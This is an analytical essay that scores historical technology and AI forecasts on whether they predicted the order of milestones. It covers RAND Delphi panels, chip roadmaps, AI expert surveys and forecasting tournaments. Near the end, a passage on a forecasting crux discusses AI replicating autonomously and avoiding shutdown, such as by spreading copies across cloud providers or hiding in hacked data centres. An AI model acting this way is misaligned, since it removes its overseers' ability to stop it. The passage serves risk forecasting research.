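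Dropping any single development gives a score between 62% and 71%. The other choices matter less. Dating translation to 2006, when Google Translate launched with much worse grammar, doesn't change the score. Dating the IQ test later, to allow for questions with diagrams, doesn't change it either, because that development is already last. Dating store payments to the late 1970s, when electronic card terminals began to spread, would put one more pair in the right order.

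The two developments in the last row are a direct brain-computer link that extends a person's intelligence, and international agreements that guarantee everyone a minimum income from the wealth automation creates. The panel's median dates for them were 2010 and 2024. Both were late on its list, so the fact that neither has happened supports its predicted order.

Most other developments on the list have no clear arrival date. Nobody can say when education became "a respectable leisure pastime", and electronically controlled artificial hands already existed in 1964. Mullins, who checked the same RAND study among others, had similar trouble with a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, because the bazooka had already entered service in 1942.

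The first six medians in the table all fall within about five years of each other, so the panel barely distinguished between them. Excluding the 15 pairs these six form, the panel ordered 27 of 40 pairs correctly (68%), so the closeness of the medians is not the main reason for its mistakes.

The IQ forecast also shows how much an order depends on wording. The panel first estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and its median was well into the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer then changed the event to a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median moved forward to 1995. When they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer the printed questions, the median moved to 1990. With its original wording, the event would have come after car autopilots on the list instead of before them.

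Experts disagreed most about distant events. On average, the middle half of their answers ran from about two-thirds to five-thirds of the median number of years away. For medians of 10 and 15 years, those ranges are about 7 to 17 years and 10 to 25 years, which overlap heavily. The experts may still have agreed about the order, since an optimist could date both events early and a pessimist could date both late. The medians don't show which event each expert put first, so a survey would have to ask about order directly.

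### The space timetable

Gordon and Helmer came closest to asking about order when they invited the space panel to object to the position of any pair of events on a list. The panel agreed closely on events in the following fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that the experts expected space programmes to follow. The table lists eleven milestones in order of the panel's medians.

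| Milestone | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Soviet crew flies past the Moon | Never |
| Global satellite communication system | July 1969 |
| American crew flies past the Moon | December 1968 |
| Crew lands on the Moon and returns | July 1969 |
| Temporary base on the Moon | Not yet |
| Reusable spacecraft that can manoeuvre in orbit | 1981 |
| Crews fly past Mars and Venus | Not yet |
| Permanent base on the Moon | Not yet |
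| Crew lands on Mars and returns | Not yet |
| Probe leaves the solar system | 1983 |
| Probe flies past Pluto | 2015 |

These dates also depend on what counts as each milestone. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon rather than just flying past it. In 1983, Pioneer 10 crossed the orbit of Neptune, then the outermost planet, but it was still within the Sun's magnetic influence.

The panel correctly ordered 14 of the 15 pairs (93%) among the six milestones that have happened. Its only mistake was placing the communication system before the American fly-by. If the five milestones that have not happened are counted as later than all six, the panel gets another 15 pairs right and 15 wrong, which lowers its score to 29 of 45 (64%).

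In 1964 NASA was already spending heavily on landing people on the Moon, and its plan required a crew to fly there before one landed. The panel's forecast of those steps largely described that plan. For later steps, the panel assumed that governments would keep paying for larger expeditions, with a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Congress cut NASA's budget after the mid-1960s. Probes cost far less than crews, and they reached the edge of the solar system before either happened.

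The space panel was good at ordering steps within a funded programme and poor at judging which programmes would keep their funding.

### What the large studies measured

Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts. It has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, usually looking thirty years ahead. The first five surveys ran from 1971 to 1992 and grew from 644 topics to 1,149. Expert panels judged that about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

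The panels found that topics the experts had expected early were generally more likely to have been realised. This suggests the experts had some skill at separating near developments from distant ones, although topics expected early also had more time to happen before the assessment. The panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised.

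The 70% figure doesn't measure whether the forecasts got the order right, as two topics show. The 1992 survey gave 2007 as the year when doctors would have treatments to stop cancer from spreading through the body. The next survey gave 2015 for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells. Together, these forecasts put cloning second. But researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered the second survey, and preventing the spread of cancer had still not been achieved when the panels checked. Yokoo points out that the method is weak at anticipating breakthroughs because a median can hide a far-sighted minority.

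Success rates from other collections of forecasts are lower. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight judges assembled by a researcher named Albright rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. If they meant that this many would come true, which Muehlhauser thinks likely, they were extremely overconfident. The judges gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere and low marks to the forecast of human hibernation.

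Kahn and Wiener gave all 100 innovations the same deadline, so their list can't be scored for order. They also published a second list of 25 innovations that they considered less likely by 2000. Comparing when innovations on the two lists arrived would roughly test whether they got the order right, but Albright's judges rated only the first list.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of risk-relevant AI capabilities may have the same problem when they use thresholds that refer to harm, because those thresholds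 depend on effects in the world as well as on what a model can do.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reviews the 1964 survey for RAND. The panels were right about artificial organs and automatic translators, for example, but they expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, and it had almost done so by 2020. This review too lists hits and misses, and it counts translation as a hit even though it arrived about forty years late and after many developments that the automation panel had expected to follow it.

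Mullins used a stricter standard, counting a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made ten years ahead, that means within three years. The invented example below compares this standard with the other two kinds of score. In 1970 a forecaster predicts event A for 1980, B for 1990 and C for 2000.

| What happened | Happened by 2020 | Within Mullins's limits | Pairs in the right order |
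|---|---|---|---|
| A 1990, B 2000, C 2010 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A 1983, B 1996, C 1991 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| A 2010, B 2000, C 1990 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, every event comes ten years late but in the predicted order. In the last row, the events come in reverse order. Both rows get full marks for whether the events happened and none for their dates, so even a date score as careful as Mullins's can't replace a score for order.

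### Estimating order from date errors

Mullins's analysis covered 423 forecasts. Those based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time and those based on expert opinion 17% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess. The difference between the experts and the random guess could have been due to chance. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

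Still, we can use Mullins's figures to estimate how well such a panel should predict order. Nineteen of the expert forecasts in the analysis came true at a known date, on average about six years earlier than predicted. Moving every date by six years wouldn't change the order, but the individual errors varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 years.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 10.6 × √2, or about 15 years. The chance that two events arrive in the predicted order is then

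P(right order) = Φ(predicted gap / 15)

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier to compare two dates.

| Gap between the two forecasts | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 75% |
| 20 years | 91% |

The automation panel's 65% is roughly what this calculation gives for a list with many small gaps. The calculation probably makes the panel look more accurate than it was, since it leaves out events that never happened and a few with very large errors. But if errors on related events are correlated, the true chances of ordering those pairs correctly are higher. Either way, a forecaster with this record who puts one capability two years before another has only about a 55% chance of being right.

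Mullins found that forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts, but longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine, so the similar success rates don't show that distant dates are equally accurate. An earlier study by the same group, limited to technology, found that forecasts beyond ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

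### The semiconductor roadmap

A roadmap differs from a survey because the people who write it intend to do the work. The best-known example began in the United States in 1992 as a plan for the chip industry. By the end of the decade it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with contributors from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The last edition came out in 2016. Chip makers, equipment suppliers and researchers looked up to fifteen years ahead and listed what each new generation of chips would need. They marked a requirement in red if nobody yet knew how to meet it.

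The 1994 edition included dates for smaller and smaller circuit features, measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The table compares those dates with the years when Intel began production at about the same size.

| Feature size in the roadmap | Planned year | Intel began production |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2003, at 90 nm |
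| 70 nm | 2010 | 2005, at 65 nm |

All ten pairs of chip generations are in the right order, even though the dates were up to five years late. But that order was almost guaranteed, because each generation was a smaller version of the one before. For example, 130 nm chips were almost certain to come before 100 nm chips.

The industry correctly ordered the steps in miniaturization and the steps in speed, but it got the order between the two wrong. The 2001 edition forecast circuits running at more than 10 gigahertz in 2010 and 22 nm chips in 2016. Intel began selling 22 nm processors in 2012, but no mainstream processor has reached 10 gigahertz, because faster switching produced more heat than designers could remove, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

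Lithography, the use of light to print circuits, is another mixed case. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Around 2000 the industry expected to move from 248 nm light to 193 nm, then 157 nm, and finally extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Lenses for 157 nm light were very difficult to make, and Intel abandoned that step in 2003. Engineers instead put water between the lens and the chip, which let them print finer lines with 193 nm light.

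EUV was much harder to develop. Glass absorbs the light, so the machines need mirrors instead of lenses, and they produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. In the late 1990s, EUV's developers hoped to have it in production by the mid-2000s. Samsung and TSMC, two of the largest chip makers, first used it for large-scale production in 2018 and 2019.

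The plan put four light sources in order, which makes six pairs, and it got five of them right. It wrongly put 157 nm before EUV. The score again makes the plan look better than it was, because it doesn't count the water-based method, which the plan left out and the industry used for more than a decade. Someone who followed the plan in 2000 to prepare for the next step would have invested in the wrong machine.

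### Polaris and the value of a schedule

PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a dependency map with durations. The US Navy introduced it in 1958 for Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Engineers gave each task an optimistic duration (a), a most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b), and PERT combined them as

expected duration = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A task that would take between 4 and 18 months, and most likely 8, had an expected duration of 9 months. Managers then added the durations along each chain of dependent tasks. The longest chain, called the critical path, gave the expected finishing date.

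This calculation tends to give dates that are too early. Suppose a missile needs an engine, which should take 20 months, and a guidance system, which should take 19. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 months, and the two are independent. PERT treats the engine as the critical path, which amounts to forecasting that it will finish last, and so gives 20 months for the pair. But the guidance system will finish last about 41% of the time, and the average wait for both is 21.2 months.

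The submarine George Washington fired two Polaris missiles from underwater in July 1960 and began its first patrol that November, years ahead of the original plan. Many people credited PERT with this success, and its use spread through government and industry. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky disputed that PERT deserved the credit in *The Polaris System Development* (1972). He found that the programme's technical staff and contractors made little real use of PERT in its early years. PERT's main value was political, because it gave the programme an image of modern management that helped keep outside officials from interfering.

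Sapolsky attributed the success to other factors, including strong political support, ample funding, competition between contractors and a willingness to change the goals. The first missile had a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of the planned 1,500. Relaxing a requirement is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it makes the programme weaker evidence for forecasting, because the missile delivered was easier to build than the one planned.

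The Polaris missile depended on a forecast by the physicist Edward Teller. In 1956 the Navy needed a much lighter nuclear warhead than any that existed, and Teller told it that weapons designers could supply one within a few years. The Navy designed the missile around that promise, and the warhead was ready in time. Teller was extrapolating a trend in his own field, and his colleagues would be the ones designing the warhead.

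### A roadmap without an industry

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University, described what it would take to scan a brain in detail and run a working copy on a computer. They divided the problem into scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model, and simulating the model. Their milestones ran from tiny animals with a fixed number of cells, such as roundworms, through insects and small mammals to humans. They thought human emulation might be possible before mid-century if copying the electrical behaviour of brain cells was enough.

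Scanning has followed roughly that sequence. Researchers had already published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 nerve cells in 1986. They completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells, in 2024, and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 2025. As with chip features, this order was to be expected, because each map was larger than the last.

Modelling has been less orderly. The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds, and no known model reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. Meanwhile, a simple simulation based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted the roles of many cells in feeding and grooming. A useful model of an insect may therefore come before a faithful one of a worm. It's too early to judge the later milestones.

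This roadmap never had the kind of backing that the other two had. No group of companies needed brain emulation to sell its next product, and no government made it a military priority. Sandberg and Bostrom could identify which steps depended on one another, but they had no power to make anyone carry them out.

### Did the roadmaps predict the order or produce it?

Gordon and Helmer discussed in 1964 how a forecast might affect the event it describes. Let f(x) be the true probability of an event after a forecast of x is published. The forecast is consistent if f(x) = x, meaning it is correct once published. Exactly one forecast is consistent if higher forecasts make the event less likely, but there may be several if higher forecasts make it more likely.

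The second case matters for roadmaps. Suppose chip makers could adopt method A or method B next, and their suppliers decide which to develop by reading the roadmap. If the roadmap gives A a 90% chance of coming first, most suppliers work on A, so its chance really is 90%. If it gives A a 10% chance, most work on B, so A's chance really is 10%. Either forecast would be accurate, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the forecasters knew which method was technically easier.

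Chip companies had good reason to follow a shared schedule, because a supplier that develops a chemical for a new kind of light can't sell it until others have built the lenses, masks and light source. A shared date lets them all be ready together. It also gives competitors a date to beat, which may help to explain why chip makers reached each size earlier than the 1994 plan. But agreement didn't guarantee success. The whole industry had planned for 157 nm light, and the lenses still weren't good enough. Plans that failed despite broad support are the best evidence of how much the technology itself determined the order.

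Funding can also change the order in which technologies arrive, even without a shared plan. Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel estimated two dates for each system, one under normal funding and one under a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait at least in half. If one weapon is 10 years away and another is 16, a crash programme that cuts the wait for the second to 8 years reverses their order. When the experts also had to guess whether a crash programme would happen, the typical spread of their answers grew.

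### How far AI development resembles these cases

The predicted order was most accurate when programmes had a short range, one engineering goal and shared funding. NASA's steps to the Moon had all three. The chip industry had a common goal and shared some research costs, and its predictions were most accurate for steps a few years away on a single measure. The longer-range plans for Mars and for processor speed were less accurate. These famous programmes are too few to show which feature mattered most, and projects that failed early seldom become well known.

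AI developers release new models every few months, and many forecasts of risk-relevant capabilities now look only one to five years ahead. Development budgets are very large, but competing companies control them and keep many of their plans secret. These companies share suppliers of chips and electricity, so parts of the hardware supply can be planned in much the same way as chip generations.

AI development has no single engineering goal that covers all five capabilities. Research automation comes closest to having a roadmap. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The order of those two steps is about as easy to predict as the order of chip sizes, because the second is a stronger version of the first. Hacking ability partly follows from the coding skills that developers want. No major developer has announced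 a plan to build a model that helps with weapons or replicates without permission. The record of roadmaps therefore gives some support to forecasts of the order in which levels of research automation will appear, but little to forecasts of whether research automation will arrive before autonomous replication.

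## Did forecasts about AI get the order of milestones right?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led three large surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked 352 researchers in 2016 about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) asked 738 researchers almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about 39 milestones, seven of them new.

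Half the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible by certain years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average reached 50%. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to, so a task may have become feasible before its first public demonstration.

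Nobody asked the respondents to put the tasks in order. In 2023 each person estimated dates for about four tasks, which is enough to compare about 6 of the 741 possible pairs of tasks. The order of the medians therefore comes from combining separate guesses by different people.

### Sixteen milestones from 2016

The table covers sixteen of the 2016 milestones for which the record is reasonably clear. Arrival dates up to 2023 are based on the writer Scott Alexander's judgements in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

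| Milestone | Median forecast, years after 2016 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3.0 | Not by 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 6.2 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 7.2 | 2022 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 7.8 | 2022 |
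| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 9.8 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 10.0 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 10.2 | 2022 |
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 2021 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | Not by the end of 2025 |
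| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2026 |

The Putnam date comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which reported in November 2025 that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam. The best human score was 90. The date for new theorems is less clear-cut. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the writer thought the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. By the autumn AI had settled far more famous problems, so 2026 is a safe date.

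We know the order of 93 pairs of milestones if we treat those reached in the same year as unordered and count unreached ones as later than everything reached by the date shown. The survey got 53 of these pairs right, a concordance of 57%. A random ordering would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. The next table accounts for all 40 mistakes.

| Milestone | Wrong pairs | What went wrong |
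|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 10 | Expected before poker and the nine other milestones reached by 2023 |
| Laundry | 10 | Expected before the Putnam contest and everything reached by 2023 except poker |
| Scene from a new angle | 7 | Expected after essays and the six milestones of 2022, but came before them |
| LEGO | 6 | Expected before essays, open-ended questions, unsettled questions, explaining moves, the new-angle scene and the Putnam contest |
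| Python programs | 3 | Expected after sorting, simple questions and transcription, but came before them |
| History essay | 3 | Expected before open-ended questions, unsettled questions and explaining moves, but came after them |
| 5 km race | 1 | Expected before the Putnam contest |

The score depends heavily on which milestones count.

| Version of the test | Pairs in the right order | Concordance |
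|---|---|---|
| All sixteen milestones | 53 of 93 | 57% |
| Only the twelve with an arrival date | 37 of 50 | 74% |
| Leave out the two mathematical milestones | 32 of 69 | 46% |
| Count laundry as reached in 2024 | 57 of 96 | 59% |
| Use only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities | 44 of 73 | 60% |

Scoring only the milestones AI has reached makes the survey's forecasts look fairly impressive, because it excludes tasks that researchers expected early but that didn't come. Nearly all the evidence of skill comes from mathematics. Researchers correctly expected the Putnam contest and new theorems to come after essays, transcription and Python, and those easy pairs raise the score. On the other pairs, they did no better than chance.

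The last version shows that the order also depends on how the survey questions are framed. When respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, their median was 7 years for a history essay and 10 for transcription. The combined results reverse that order, with 9.6 years for the essay and 7.8 for transcription. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves involves further choices. These choices may affect some tasks more than others, which could also change the order.

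### Mathematics before housework

The clearest mistakes are about mathematics and manual work. In 2023, researchers expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house before AI could do research-level mathematics. Their median forecasts were 17 years for the wiring, 22 years for proving publishable theorems, and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

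In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The median forecast for such a result had been 2050.

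The survey requires the machine to work without further human input, which leaves some room to dispute whether the mathematical results count. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies seeing it. But the requirement for wiring a house is just as strict, and no known robot can do that from a one-sentence instruction. Wiring was forecast to come five years before proving new theorems and ten years before solving a famous open problem, so the predicted order was wrong in both cases.

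Laundry is harder to score. In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes. The following April, Dyna Robotics reported a robot that folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed. By early 2026, Weave Robotics was selling a home laundry folder that took at least half an hour per load and had remote human operators to help when it got stuck. But the survey milestone required the quality and speed of a clothing-shop employee. It is unclear whether any robot has reached that standard since, so the scoring above stops at the end of 2025 for manual tasks. Even if one did in 2026, that was after the Putnam result, whereas respondents to the 2016 survey expected laundry folding 28 years before Putnam.

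Other physical skills have improved faster. The winning time in Beijing's humanoid robot half-marathon fell from two hours and 40 minutes in April 2025 to about 50 minutes a year later, faster than the human world record. Running a marked course requires much less handling of soft, tangled objects than folding shirts does, so a forecaster who treated all robotics as one category would have missed this difference in progress.

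Mathematics probably came early partly because computers can check formal proofs, so developers can generate huge numbers of attempts and train on the ones that work. Robots learn partly from physical trials, which are slow and can cause damage. The 2016 respondents may also have ranked tasks by how rare the skill is among humans, which is a mistake in light of Moravec's observation about chess and vision.

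The same pattern appears in the task closest to a risk-relevant capability, which the 2023 survey described as finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) charts the 39 tasks by median forecast and places this one after folding laundry, assembling LEGO and the 5 km race. In August 2025 automated systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched real flaws in widely used open-source software. None of the three physical tasks had been achieved by then. Anyone who used the survey to set priorities would have wrongly prepared for AI that handles objects before AI that handles software.

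The order in the 2023 survey is also inconsistent. Respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047, yet the median dates for replacing surgeons and AI researchers are later. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do everything a surgeon does, and a dependency map would have exposed this contradiction. Different people answered the different questions. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap between the tasks version and the occupations version, though the wording is one possible explanation.

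### Five years, whatever the task

Alexander estimated in 2023 that the 2022 survey did worse, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. That corresponds to putting roughly 53% to 60% of task pairs in the right order. At the time, AI had not yet achieved most of the tasks.

Respondents also misjudged what AI could already do. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast in the 2022 survey for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Asking about finished tasks may have confused respondents, who could have assumed they had misread the question. ChatGPT gives a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. It met five more milestones that the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

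Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. The 2022 medians in his table support this. Sixteen of the 32 are exactly 2027, five years after the survey, including those for laundry, LEGO and the Putnam contest. These sixteen medians may contain little more information than a single forecast, and they give no order for 120 pairs of tasks, nearly a quarter of the total.

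ChatGPT also shows a limit on any forecast of order. Its release met five milestones at once, so all ten pairs of those milestones were tied. If a single training run produces several abilities together, the order in which people notice them may depend on what testers try first.

### Did the errors have a common cause?

Forecasts can get the dates wrong but the order right if every milestone arrives early by the same number of years. Something like this happened with the ten milestones in the first table that were reached by 2023. They arrived 2.8 years early on average, and none was off by more than seven years. Part of this earliness is a selection effect, since milestones that ran late could not have arrived by 2023.

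Even in this group, the errors had a standard deviation of about two years. That is small for a forecast made in 2016, but seven of the ten medians were within three years of one another, and the survey ordered only 16 of the 29 settled pairs correctly.

The errors ran in opposite directions across fields. The Putnam result came about 25 years earlier than respondents forecast and new theorems about 33 years earlier, while laundry was at least four years late. Misjudging the overall speed of AI therefore can't fully explain the errors.

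Levermore (2023) judged the forecasts more favorably in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, after checking which of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Multiplying the forecast times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which keeps the overall pace but destroys the order, worsened it to 0.31.

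That shuffle is close to a test of order, and it suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks were nearer. But Levermore ran it only once, and a forecast can do well on it by separating tasks due within a few years from tasks due in decades. A low probability for the Putnam contest was a good forecast in February 2023, but by the end of 2025 the expectation behind it looked badly wrong. Levermore noticed that writing and coding were ahead of the forecasts while games and robotics were behind, a split that has since grown.

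New evidence between surveys changed the expected order of milestones as well as their dates. From 2022 to 2023 the medians moved one year earlier on average, but with a standard deviation of two years, and 11 of the 32 tasks moved later. If the news had affected only the general pace of AI, the medians would have moved together. Revisions between earlier surveys were larger. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2034 for a machine-written bestseller, 25 years earlier than the figure they give for 2016. They link the change to progress in language models. Between 2016 and 2022 the median for the Putnam contest moved 24 years earlier, which was the right direction, while the median for laundry moved more than five years later.

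The website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that about half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and the rest were about effects in the world. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A forecaster could therefore have ordered the benchmarks correctly but misjudged where the social effects would fall among them.

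### Do skilled forecasters do better?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, brought AI researchers and superforecasters together in a tournament. The researchers knew the technology but seldom practised forecasting, while the superforecasters had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments but knew less about AI. The institute reviewed the early results in 2025.

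In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Both groups expected slower progress on all four than occurred, which suggests they shared an error across tests of reading, knowledge and mathematics. The tournament provides less evidence about order, because all four tests measure work that language models do, and the largest errors in the Grace surveys were in the order of that kind of work relative to physical tasks.

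Larger collections of forecasts also suggest that AI is difficult for skilled forecasters. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecast beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 on the AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. The AI questions may just have been harder than the rest.

For its study of AI and biological risk, also from 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected that ability to arrive after 2030, but testing in 2025 found that a model already had it.

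The experts placed the capability more than five years in the future when it had already arrived. This doesn't make their conditional estimate wrong, since the fivefold increase describes the capability's effect whenever it came. But it makes the estimate less useful for planning, because a government that accepted both answers would have scheduled its safeguards for the 2030s, including the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the experts thought would remove most of the added risk.

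The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters may provide a better test of order. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. Recent rounds have covered robotics, security and AI research. If panel members date events in all three fields, the institute will be able to check the order each person predicted. This isn't possible with the Grace surveys because each respondent saw only a few tasks.

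### Conditional forecasts about AI risk

The institute has also tried something close to a cross-impact matrix. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The term here meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

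For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes", then how likely they would think catastrophe was after a "yes" and after a "no". This is the same kind of judgement as a cell in Gordon's matrix, but people are less likely to be unsure which event comes first, because the first has to happen by 2030 and the second can happen as late as 2100.

The institute measured a question's value of information, which is how much people expect the answer to change their own belief, and its value of discrimination, which is how far the answer should bring two people's beliefs together.

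| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 30% | 2% |
| Belief after a "yes" | 27% | 5% |
| Belief after a "no" | 17% | 0.9% |

The gap is now 19 percentage points. It would be 22 after a "yes" and about 16 after a "no". If the chance of a "yes" is 16%, the average of their two estimates, the expected gap is 17 points, so resolving the question should close about a tenth of the disagreement.

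Almost all of this comes from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is. If both thought "yes" equally likely, and the worried person stayed more worried whatever the answer, the expected gap between them would not shrink, because each person's average future belief has to equal their present one. A good crux therefore needs two people who expect different answers and would both take the result seriously.

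The best question for bringing the sceptics and the worried group together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI system could replicate autonomously, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The answer bears on two things they disagreed about, how soon AI would far surpass people and whether it would be able to overpower them. A positive finding would give the sceptics a reason for concern, and the worried group would have reason to be less concerned if years passed without one.

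Even so, the question was expected to narrow the gap for the median pair only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Most of the disagreement came from longer-term expectations and broader views about how quickly the world changes. Eight weeks of debate also did little to narrow the gap, leaving the medians at 20% and 0.12%.

The institute compared the value of each question with that of an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For at least half the people in each group, some question was worth 5% to 10% as much as the oracle. Even that small percentage can represent a noticeable change of mind. For example, a question that valuable could have a 20% chance of a "yes" and move a worried person's probability of the catastrophe from 25% to 6.2% after a "yes" or 29.7% after a "no".

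Like many forecasts of order, the replication question has an unclear threshold. One reader of the results asked what "avoiding being deactivated" required. It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies so that other copies take over when one is shut down, or breaking into secured private computing centres and running there undetected. The second is much harder and requires considerable hacking ability. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030. Until then, its conditional forecasts record what the two groups believe would change their minds, and those beliefs may be wrong.

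## In what order have the risk-relevant capabilities arrived so far?

The order in which the five capabilities have arrived depends on the threshold used for each. The table lists a weak and a strong threshold for each capability. The weak threshold is an early and limited form of the capability, and the strong threshold is much closer to what could cause large-scale harm. Unless marked as probable, the dates are when the evidence became public.

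| Capability | Weak threshold | Date | Strong threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
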